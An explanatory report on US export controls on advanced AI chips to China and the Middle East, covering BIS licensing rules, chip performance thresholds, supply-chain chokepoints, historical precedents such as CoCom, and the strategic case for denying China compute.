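# Export controls on AI chips to China and the Middle East: denial versus engagement

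## What the controls cover and how they have changed since 2022

United States export controls on AI chips govern who outside the country may buy, and lately who may rent, the processors that companies use to train and run advanced AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. BIS issued the first broad version, aimed at China, in October 2022. It has rewritten the rules several times since, and they now also apply to buyers in the Gulf states, Southeast Asia and Brazil.

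There are two competing approaches to these rules, denial and engagement. Denial means keeping a rival from getting or using advanced chips, to preserve or widen a lead. Engagement means selling under conditions, so that American companies earn the revenue and foreign buyers come to depend on American technology, which gives Washington leverage over them. Companies have financial interests on both sides. Nvidia, which designs the best-known AI chips, earns more if sales go ahead, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop AI models, compete with the Chinese companies that would be buying.

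### Chips and clusters

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to repeatedly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. An AI model is essentially a very long list of learned numbers, called weights, and almost all the work of creating or using the model is this multiplication and addition. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these operations at a time, whereas an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does thousands at once. People in the field call the computing power available for this work "compute" and often measure it in H100 equivalents.

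Engineers train a model by running large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights slightly after each batch. One chip would take far too long, so they divide the work among thousands of chips or more, linked into a training cluster. The chips must constantly exchange partial results, and if the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Link speed therefore matters as well as how fast each chip calculates, and the first version of the controls failed on this point.

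Producing one answer with a trained model takes much less computation than training it. But every answer requires new calculations with the model's weights, so a service with millions of users needs many chips just to run the model. A shortage of chips limits both the models a country's companies can train and the number of customers they can serve.

### How an export license works

An export license is BIS's permission to make a sale that the regulations otherwise forbid. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use.

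The items are on the Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each type of sensitive good. BIS's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, added the codes 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by shipping the chips inside a server. The requirement also covers chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. Without that extension, it would miss most of the chips it targets, because Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them.

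BIS sorts destination countries into overlapping groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile concerns, while A:5 and A:6 contain friendly ones. Membership in a friendly group takes precedence. For example, the destination-based chip controls exclude Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6.

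An export can require a license because of its end user, even when the destination alone would not require one. Since late 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country has needed a license for controlled chips wherever it wants to install them. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, noted that BIS had never before based a control on the location of a buyer's headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, after some confusion about whether it did. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organizations that face extra restrictions. The 2022 rule also controlled end use, requiring a license for certain goods meant for a supercomputer in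 China, whoever the buyer was.

How much a license requirement restricts exports depends on the standard BIS uses to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. The 2022 rule applied the presumption of denial to nearly all chip sales to China and kept case-by-case review for chipmaking goods going to American and allied companies with operations there. In 2023, BIS adopted a more lenient standard, the presumption of approval, for most buyers in the Middle East.

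In examples from CSET, BIS would probably refuse to let a seller ship H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. It would probably approve the same shipment to a Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company.

### How the law measures a chip

The main legal measure of a chip's power is its total processing performance, or TPP. BIS set out the present formula in October 2023, in a second rule with almost the same title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

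TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already include it, so in practice one can take the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

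1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The formula includes bit length because a chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. Without the adjustment, a maker could change a chip's score by quoting a different number format. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts. Makers must also use the figure for dense matrices, which leaves out the speed a chip can gain by skipping zeros. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold.

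TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, not how fast it reads its memory or exchanges data with neighboring chips. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has more and faster memory but practically the same TPP.

### Chips designed to fall just under the line

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if its processing performance reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A designer could therefore avoid the license requirement by bringing either number below its threshold.

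In August 2022, ahead of the general rule, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Fortune (2023) reported that this put $400 million of expected sales to China at risk in a single quarter, which gave Nvidia a strong reason to make chips it could still legally sell there. By November it was selling the A800, a version of its A100 with the link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800 by cutting the H100's link speed by about half, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, all used the H800.

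BIS decided that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, and in October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself for a chip to be controlled. This test covered the A800 and H800, but a buyer could get around it by using a larger number of smaller chips to reach the same computing power. Simply lowering the threshold would have covered gaming chips and outdated data-center chips that, as CSET pointed out, the government did not want to control.

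BIS's solution was a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. Suppose a designer takes a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 6 and splits it into three equal parts. Each part has a TPP of only 1,600, but its density is still 6. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) observed that BIS put the density limit at 5.92, just below the A100's 6.04. For data-center chips going to China, the 2023 rule worked as follows:

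| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | License, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS before shipment |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS before shipment |
| Anything lower | | None under this rule |

Chips that nobody designs or markets for data centers got lighter treatment. Even the most powerful gaming chips needed only advance notice to BIS.

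The new rule blocked sales of the A800 and H800 to China, but companies still had an incentive to design chips just below the limit, since under any limit those are the most valuable chips they can sell freely. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, and the US government kept changing its policy on that chip for much of 2025.

### The main steps since 2022

- **October 2022:** BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to China. It cited their use in weapons design, military planning and the surveillance of citizens.
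- **October 2023:** Besides changing the thresholds, BIS extended the controls to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among them, and one of BIS's aims was to prevent diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to buyers who may not have them.
- **January 2025:** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide and sorted more than 100 countries into tiers. The Trump administration shelved it in May, days before it was due to take effect, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported, though it stayed on the books until November 2026.
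- **April to July 2025:** The Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on the H20, which, in the words of Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*, limited the chip's "commercial viability". In July the government reversed itself and told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses.
- **January 2026:** A month after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of that class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions.
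- **July 2026:** BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a friendly country group and gave its government and a list of approved companies license-free access to advanced chips. The terms are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).
- **November 2026:** BIS extended the controls to remote access, which means renting the use of chips in someone else's data center without ever receiving them. Suppliers now need a license for chips bound for any data center that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s; the same rule added license requirements for five more countries and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

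### Denial and engagement in practice

Neither administration has stuck to one policy. The Biden administration began with denial, but its 2023 rule presumed approval for most sales to the Gulf and let exporters ship weaker data-center chips to China after notifying the government. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule and made H200 sales possible. It then issued the remote access rule, which The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) described as the administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI-related exports.

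From December 2025 through May 2026, the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies, according to congressional data in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The approvals do not show how many chips arrived. If all the approved chips were of the H200's class, their combined computing power would be roughly 1,200 times the level at which the November rule starts to apply to a foreign data center.

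The two policies can apply to the same chip and customer. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS weighs a Chinese company's application for H200s on its merits if the chips are for a data center in China, but starts from a presumption of denial if they are for the company's own data center in Germany.

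## Why advanced chips are treated as a strategic resource

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, with memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Yet the US government decides whether a company in Shenzhen may buy the chips. It has this power because only a few firms can carry out each of the hardest steps in making an advanced chip, and nearly all of those firms are in the United States or in places that rely on it for their security. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, because a government with power over the few firms that can do it can cut everyone else off.

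### From design to server

Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI computing power by chip designer, shows that Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100 chips in the last quarter of 2025, about three times as much computing power as Google, the next largest. Huawei, a Chinese company, shipped the equivalent of 132,000.

Engineers cannot place billions of transistors by hand, so they use software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout a factory can produce. Every advanced chip depends on software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA, according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens EDA has a German owner but grew out of an Oregon company, Mentor Graphics.

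A factory then builds the layout on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. A lithography machine uses light to project each pattern onto the wafer, and other machines etch the wafer, add material and check for defects. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* identifies the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of EUV machines and the largest toolmaker overall, with revenue of $27.5 billion. The rest of the top five are the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

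TSMC makes the B300's processor. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* put its share of contract chipmaking at 73% in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce, another research firm, put it at 72.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Both figures include chips for phones and cars, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chips. TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

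The B300 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three makers of HBM, two South Korean and one American. CXMT, a Chinese company, appears only in the figures for memory chips in general, where its share rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

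TSMC next mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring (a process it calls CoWoS), because conventional packaging cannot provide enough connections between them. Finally, companies such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta or America's Dell and Supermicro build the finished chips into servers. More firms can do this work, so controlling it gives a government less leverage.

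| Stage | Leading firms | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | 65.5% of AI computing power shipped, Q4 2025 | Voronoi |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Over 85% together | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | TechInsights |
| Contract fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75%, Q3 2026; Samsung 6%, China's SMIC 5% | Counterpoint Research |
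| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18%, Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Supplies all four of the largest US designers | Epoch AI |

Some of these stages limit production more than others. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A chip designer that wants more processors can outbid phone makers for them, but it can't do the same for HBM because the big AI chip designers already take nearly all of it. Epoch AI reported that the shortage should last through 2027. Chinese companies were major buyers of HBM until the United States restricted sales. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4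 billion.

### When concentration becomes power

Few suppliers alone do not make a product strategic. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the product's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect on the country that companies or branches of the military ignore in their own decisions. Nationalization is the degree to which countries compete over that effect. Because the factors multiply, a low score on any of them lowers the overall strategic level. For example, basic medical research is important and companies do too little of it, but its benefits spread easily to other countries, which limits its strategic level. Chips have a clear externality because Nvidia earns the revenue from a sale to China but would not bear the harm if the chips strengthened China's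 military.

Advanced chips matter less as weapons parts than one might expect. Bradford, Li and Waxman pointed out in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the newest American stealth fighter still uses systems with chips of a type about twenty years old, far less advanced than those in an iPhone. The strategic case for controlling the most advanced chips therefore depends heavily on what AI can do for an economy and a military.

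Ding and Dafoe classed integrated circuits from 1980 onward as a dependency, a product with few substitutes whose supply an adversary could cut off. Their earlier example is nitrate, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War and imported from Chile until the British navy blockaded Germany. Germany still fought for four years, partly because its chemists had learned to make nitrates from nitrogen in the air.

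Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explained how companies looking for efficiency come to depend on a few hubs, because a large supplier often has lower costs and learns faster than its competitors. The hubs then become hard to replace, although nobody built them as instruments of power. A government that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or deny others its use (the chokepoint effect).

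A government can use the chokepoint effect only if it has legal or physical control over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies capable of using that control. If the hubs are in several countries, their governments have to cooperate. The target also has to depend on the network. Farrell and Newman compared the internet with SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries payment messages for about 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and Europe could together cut a country's banks off from SWIFT. The United States could monitor a great deal of foreign internet traffic, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering American companies to shut other countries out.

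The United States has the institutions to restrict chip exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority with no expiration date, and BIS runs the licensing system. Controlling the hubs is harder because ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix are foreign companies. Washington can ask their governments to impose matching controls or claim authority over the companies' products directly.

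### The foreign direct product rule

The legal basis for that claim is the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad can fall under US export regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is one. The B300 is linked to the United States in both ways, through its design and through the American machines in TSMC's factories.

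This link is only the first condition. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) shows that each version of the rule also specifies which foreign products it covers and which destinations, end users or end uses. BIS's usual tests then determine whether the seller needs a license. TSMC can therefore use the same American machines to make a phone chip for a Chinese customer and an AI chip for Nvidia, and need a license only to ship the AI chip to China.

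The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but the US government has used it much more widely since 2020, when it applied a version to Huawei. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS extended that version in 2022 to other Chinese organizations involved in advanced computing, and announced versions for Russia and Belarus within a day of the invasion of Ukraine.

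American law alone does not compel a factory in Taiwan to follow US export controls, but TSMC has strong practical reasons to comply because it needs American machines, spare parts and design software, and sells to American customers. A factory that used no American technology would be outside these controls, so each expansion of them gives foreign companies another reason to look for suppliers outside the United States.

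### Controls on the tools

If the United States controlled only finished chips, China could buy chipmaking machines and produce its own. Blocking the sale of one lithography machine denies the buyer far more chips than blocking the sale of one AI chip, because the machine would have made chips for years.

In December 2024 BIS further restricted tools and components, adding 140 companies to the Entity List, widening the foreign direct product rule and restricting HBM (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*). BIS wrote in the rule's abstract that the new foreign direct product provisions were meant to impair the ability of certain countries and companies to make advanced chips. It also clarified the controls on software keys, which unlock software tools. In 2025 American officials negotiated with Japan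 and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML from servicing their machines at Chinese factories. Those machines may be of little use without their makers' engineers.

Large parts of the trade remain legal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists some equipment and tools, older generations of chipmaking technology and many materials as still available to China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it sells older types there. China accounted for 42% of its business in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the second, according to the Taipei Times (2025). ASML expected that share to fall, but the figure shows how much a Dutch company could lose by following American policy.

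### How far the comparison with oil and uranium holds

People often compare chips to oil because both are inputs to an entire economy. Farrell and Newman used oil as an example of a market that is hard to weaponize, since it has so many sellers that there is no single point of control. By this measure, chips are a much better instrument of pressure than oil.

A chip cutoff also takes effect more slowly than an oil cutoff. A country burns its oil and soon needs more, but it can use its chips for years, so it would notice little in the first months. Over time it would fall behind because its computing power could not grow. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the total supply of AI computing power is growing so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of it even if no chip ever wore out. If a country with 20% of the world's AI computing power could no longer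 buy or make chips, and the world total doubled every year, its share would fall to 10% after one year and 5% after two, even though all its chips still worked.

Enriched uranium is a closer match for advanced chips in some ways. Few countries can produce it, because turning raw material into a usable product is so difficult, and inspectors can measure how much exists. Chips are countable too, at least in principle. Epoch AI can usually work out a chipmaker's sales to within a factor of about 1.5 from company reports and analysts' estimates. A regulator with access to sales records could be much more accurate.

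But AI chips have no threshold quantity like uranium's, because more computing power improves AI by degrees. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb. A stockpile of AI chips also falls behind newer chips within a few years, whereas uranium-235 keeps for millions.

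Software matters as well. Bradford and colleagues contrasted the roughly 10,000 top chips reportedly behind ChatGPT with the about 2,000 weaker ones that the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had used to match ChatGPT's results. The comparison exaggerates the difference because DeepSeek worked about two years later, when methods had improved everywhere, and its figure left out earlier experiments. Still, better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, and nobody can do the equivalent with uranium in a bomb, so a country's chip count is only a rough guide to its AI capabilities.

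A country without oil or uranium deposits cannot create its own supply. Chips are manufactured, so China can try to make its own, as Germany did with nitrates. The attempt would be slow and expensive because China would have to reproduce the work of several of the world's most specialized companies.

### Allies and the experience of CoCom

The United States has tried to coordinate technology controls with its allies before. In 1949 it helped set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, whose other members were most of its NATO allies and Japan. The members met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machines. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and it disbanded in 1994.

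*Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reviews CoCom's record. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members kept to a short list of militarily important goods. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated that restrictions on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Both estimates come from officials who administered controls or wanted stricter ones, and neither can separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the Soviet economy's inefficiency.

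By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had around a thousand KGB agents working to steal foreign technology, but companies in allied countries also sold it what it wanted. CoCom members could request exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s they requested thousands a year. The best-known breach involved Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which sold advanced milling equipment that helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba at first refused to sell to the Soviet buyers, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling them similar machines.

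The controls also expanded. In 1976 an American study, the Bucy Report, recommended controlling the knowledge needed to design and manufacture products more than the products themselves. Today's controls on chipmaking tools follow the same logic. But focusing on knowledge made military and civilian technology harder to separate. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States pressed its allies to restrict even common personal computers. It also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct, and the allies objected that this had little to do with their shared security.

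*Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that cooperation against China will be more difficult than it was against the Soviet Union. China threatens most American allies less directly than the Soviet Union did, trades with them far more, and is much better at absorbing foreign technology. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is no help because it includes Russia, names no target countries, and leaves licensing decisions to each member. Washington has therefore relied on separate agreements with a few governments.

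The present controls do have one important advantage over CoCom's. The Soviet Union could play several makers of milling machines against each other, but ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. With fewer suppliers, Washington has fewer governments to persuade, but each of them has more power over the policy. By withdrawing, the Netherlands could weaken the present controls more than any one country could have weakened CoCom's controls on most goods.

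### China's chokepoints

China has a strong position of its own in rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, motors, precision machinery and weapons, and it refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets containing them. That spring the United States restricted sales of chip design software and Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By August it had reversed both restrictions, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. Nvidia had also lobbied hard to sell the H20, so the minerals may not have been the only reason.

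The two governments clashed again that autumn. In late September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In October China announced broader rare earth controls that would have applied even to some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as the foreign direct product rule applies to foreign-made chips. TrendForce reported that ASML was among the companies at risk because it uses Chinese rare earths in critical components. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October, both sides suspended their new rules.

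Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's review of January 2025 to June 2026, describes a shift from using export controls mainly for national security toward using them as a tool of foreign policy. China's leverage over magnets probably contributed to this shift. That leverage takes effect faster than American leverage over chips, because a car factory that runs out of magnets has to stop, while a data center that cannot buy new chips keeps running on its old ones. In the longer term, other countries can open mines and refineries, just as China can build chip factories.

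China has also controlled exports of some AI technology since August 2020, when it revised its list of technologies that companies need a license to export. The additions included technology for recommending content to individual users based on their data. At the time, the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, which depends on such technology. The revision gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the recommendation algorithm.

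Such controls give Beijing much less power over the United States than rare earths do, because American companies develop competing AI technology.

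## The case for denial: how fewer chips become a lead in AI

The argument for denying China advanced chips has three steps. Fewer chips leave Chinese companies with less computing power. They then develop weaker models, or take longer to develop equally good ones, and can serve fewer users. As a result, China has less military, cyber and economic power than it otherwise would. The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good, but the third is much harder to test.

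Before 2022, American officials followed a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. President Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan abandoned this approach in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a few weeks before BIS issued the first broad chip controls. He said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

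Under a sliding scale, officials know which chips to release as better ones appear, but the new goal didn't define how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian described asking people in Washington in 2026 how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. The Trump administration moved partway back toward the sliding scale by allowing sales of the H200, which is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

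Dario Amodei made a more ambitious case for denial in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that would be short of chips. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, there would be two AI powers. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while, and they might make their lead last by using it to build better AI.

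Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that compute would probably decide the AI competition with China, because the most advanced AI increasingly rewards scale. Feith granted that China has excellent engineers and enormous energy resources, but said the United States and its allies have a substantial advantage in compute. This argument does not rely on a date for superhuman AI.

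### From chips to computing power

Fewer chips mean less computing power unless China can make up the difference. It makes its own chips, smuggles American ones and rents others abroad. Even so, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* projects that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. If that is right, the controls have left large gaps, but Washington still has many chips it could withhold.

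China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. But as Qian pointed out, China is limited most by its supply of advanced chips and memory, which more electricity does not increase.

A more serious objection is that China needs only one lab with enough chips to match the best American labs, even if it has far fewer chips overall. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* made this argument while projecting that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. China could probably already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American ones at the time, and perhaps several times that. On this view, controls would start to constrain China only when a single model needs millions of chips, which might happen by 2030.

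The 16-fold estimate partly answers this objection because it compares labs rather than countries. Labs also need chips for much more than one huge training run. Qian cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI and Anthropic would cut the share of their combined compute used for pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. The share used for post-training, in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results, would rise from about 5% to 55%. If China gave most of its chips to one lab, that lab could do more of this work, but other Chinese developers and their customers would have less compute.

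### How much time a compute advantage is worth

AI models improve fairly smoothly as developers use more compute to train them. In Amodei's made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same amount of ability, so a developer with more compute can reach a given level of ability sooner.

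Suppose two countries know the same algorithms, and one has R times as much compute as the other. Usable compute, meaning physical computing power adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it, grows in both countries by a factor of g each year. The country that is behind reaches the leader's present level after t years, when

g^t = R, so t = log R / log g

With illustrative values of R = 10 and g = 4.5, the lead is 1.53 years, or about 18 months. The table gives the lead in months for other values.

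| Yearly growth (g) | R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| 13 | 3 | 11 | 13 |

Faster growth shortens the lead in time, though the difference in ability at any given moment stays the same. Halving China's compute lengthens the lead by the same number of months whatever the ratio was before. At the highest growth rate in the table, halving adds only about three months, and adding a full year would require cutting China's compute by a factor of 13.

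Current estimates of g are indirect. The Institute for Progress calculated from past trends that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies a g of about 13. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year. That figure leaves out growth in spending, and if a company also tripled its training budget every year, its g would be 12, close to the institute's figure. Progress has also sped up since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models not trained to do this. A g of 4.5 is therefore probably too low for 2026, which means the 18-month lead is probably too long.

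Even 13 months is about twice the observed lead. On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Institute for Progress attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 months for Chinese labs. Under the formula, having four times as many chips would gain them the same amount of time.

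There is little evidence behind the distillation estimate, and Chinese labs have other ways to benefit from being second. ChinaTalk notes that they can buy the training data and practice environments that American labs used a few months earlier, at a much lower price. It also estimates that the American lead is perhaps two months longer than public releases suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

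The value of chip controls therefore depends on how well American companies protect their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic reports early evidence that its defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If distillation stopped working altogether, the formula implies that China's lag would grow toward 13 months, even if its chip supply stayed the same.

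There is some direct evidence that losing compute delays models. The Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it lost access to advanced chips after Washington tightened its rules on renting them in late 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Feith told the Senate that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also publicly called the chip shortage a major constraint. The executives have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses weak results and supports requests for state help, but companies don't usually delay products to support an argument about trade policy.

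### DeepSeek and the efficiency objection

The main objection to the second link is that better algorithms can substitute for chips. DeepSeek is the usual example. In December 2024 the company released V3, which came close to the best American models on some tasks and which it said cost about $6 million to train. A month later it released R1, which added reinforcement learning, a method that teaches a model to reason through problems by rewarding it for correct answers. Nvidia's share price then fell about 17%.

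V3 contained real engineering advances. DeepSeek further developed a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model is used for each piece of text. It also found better ways to manage the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them for every new word. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to make better use of limited computing power.

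But DeepSeek had more chips than the training cost suggested. Like the company's figure of about 2,000 chips, the $6 million left out earlier experiments. Amodei cited a report by SemiAnalysis that the company had about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion, and guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had. They were a mix of three types:

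- H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023
- H20s, which were still legal in January 2025
- H100s, which were never legal to sell there, so DeepSeek must have obtained any it had through smuggling

Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls. If the reported mix of chips is even roughly right, the controls had not yet made DeepSeek very short of chips. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the controls had failed or that scarcity had made its engineers more inventive.

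Amodei also argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as the leading American models from about a year earlier should cost three or four times less to train. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been on trend. He was comparing V3 with his own company's product and did not disclose its exact cost.

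His broader reply is that developers use efficiency gains to build better models. When a new method halves the cost of training, a lab with 16 times as many chips can use it on all of them. In the lead-time formula, an improvement that both sides adopt leaves R, and therefore the lead, unchanged. If only Chinese labs had the improvement, and g were 13, a twofold gain would shorten the lead by about three months and a tenfold gain by about 11, for as long as American labs failed to copy it.

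DeepSeek published its methods, so they were not hard to copy. To make up for having fewer chips, Chinese labs would need to keep finding large improvements that stayed secret or that American labs could not use. Labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover improvements faster.

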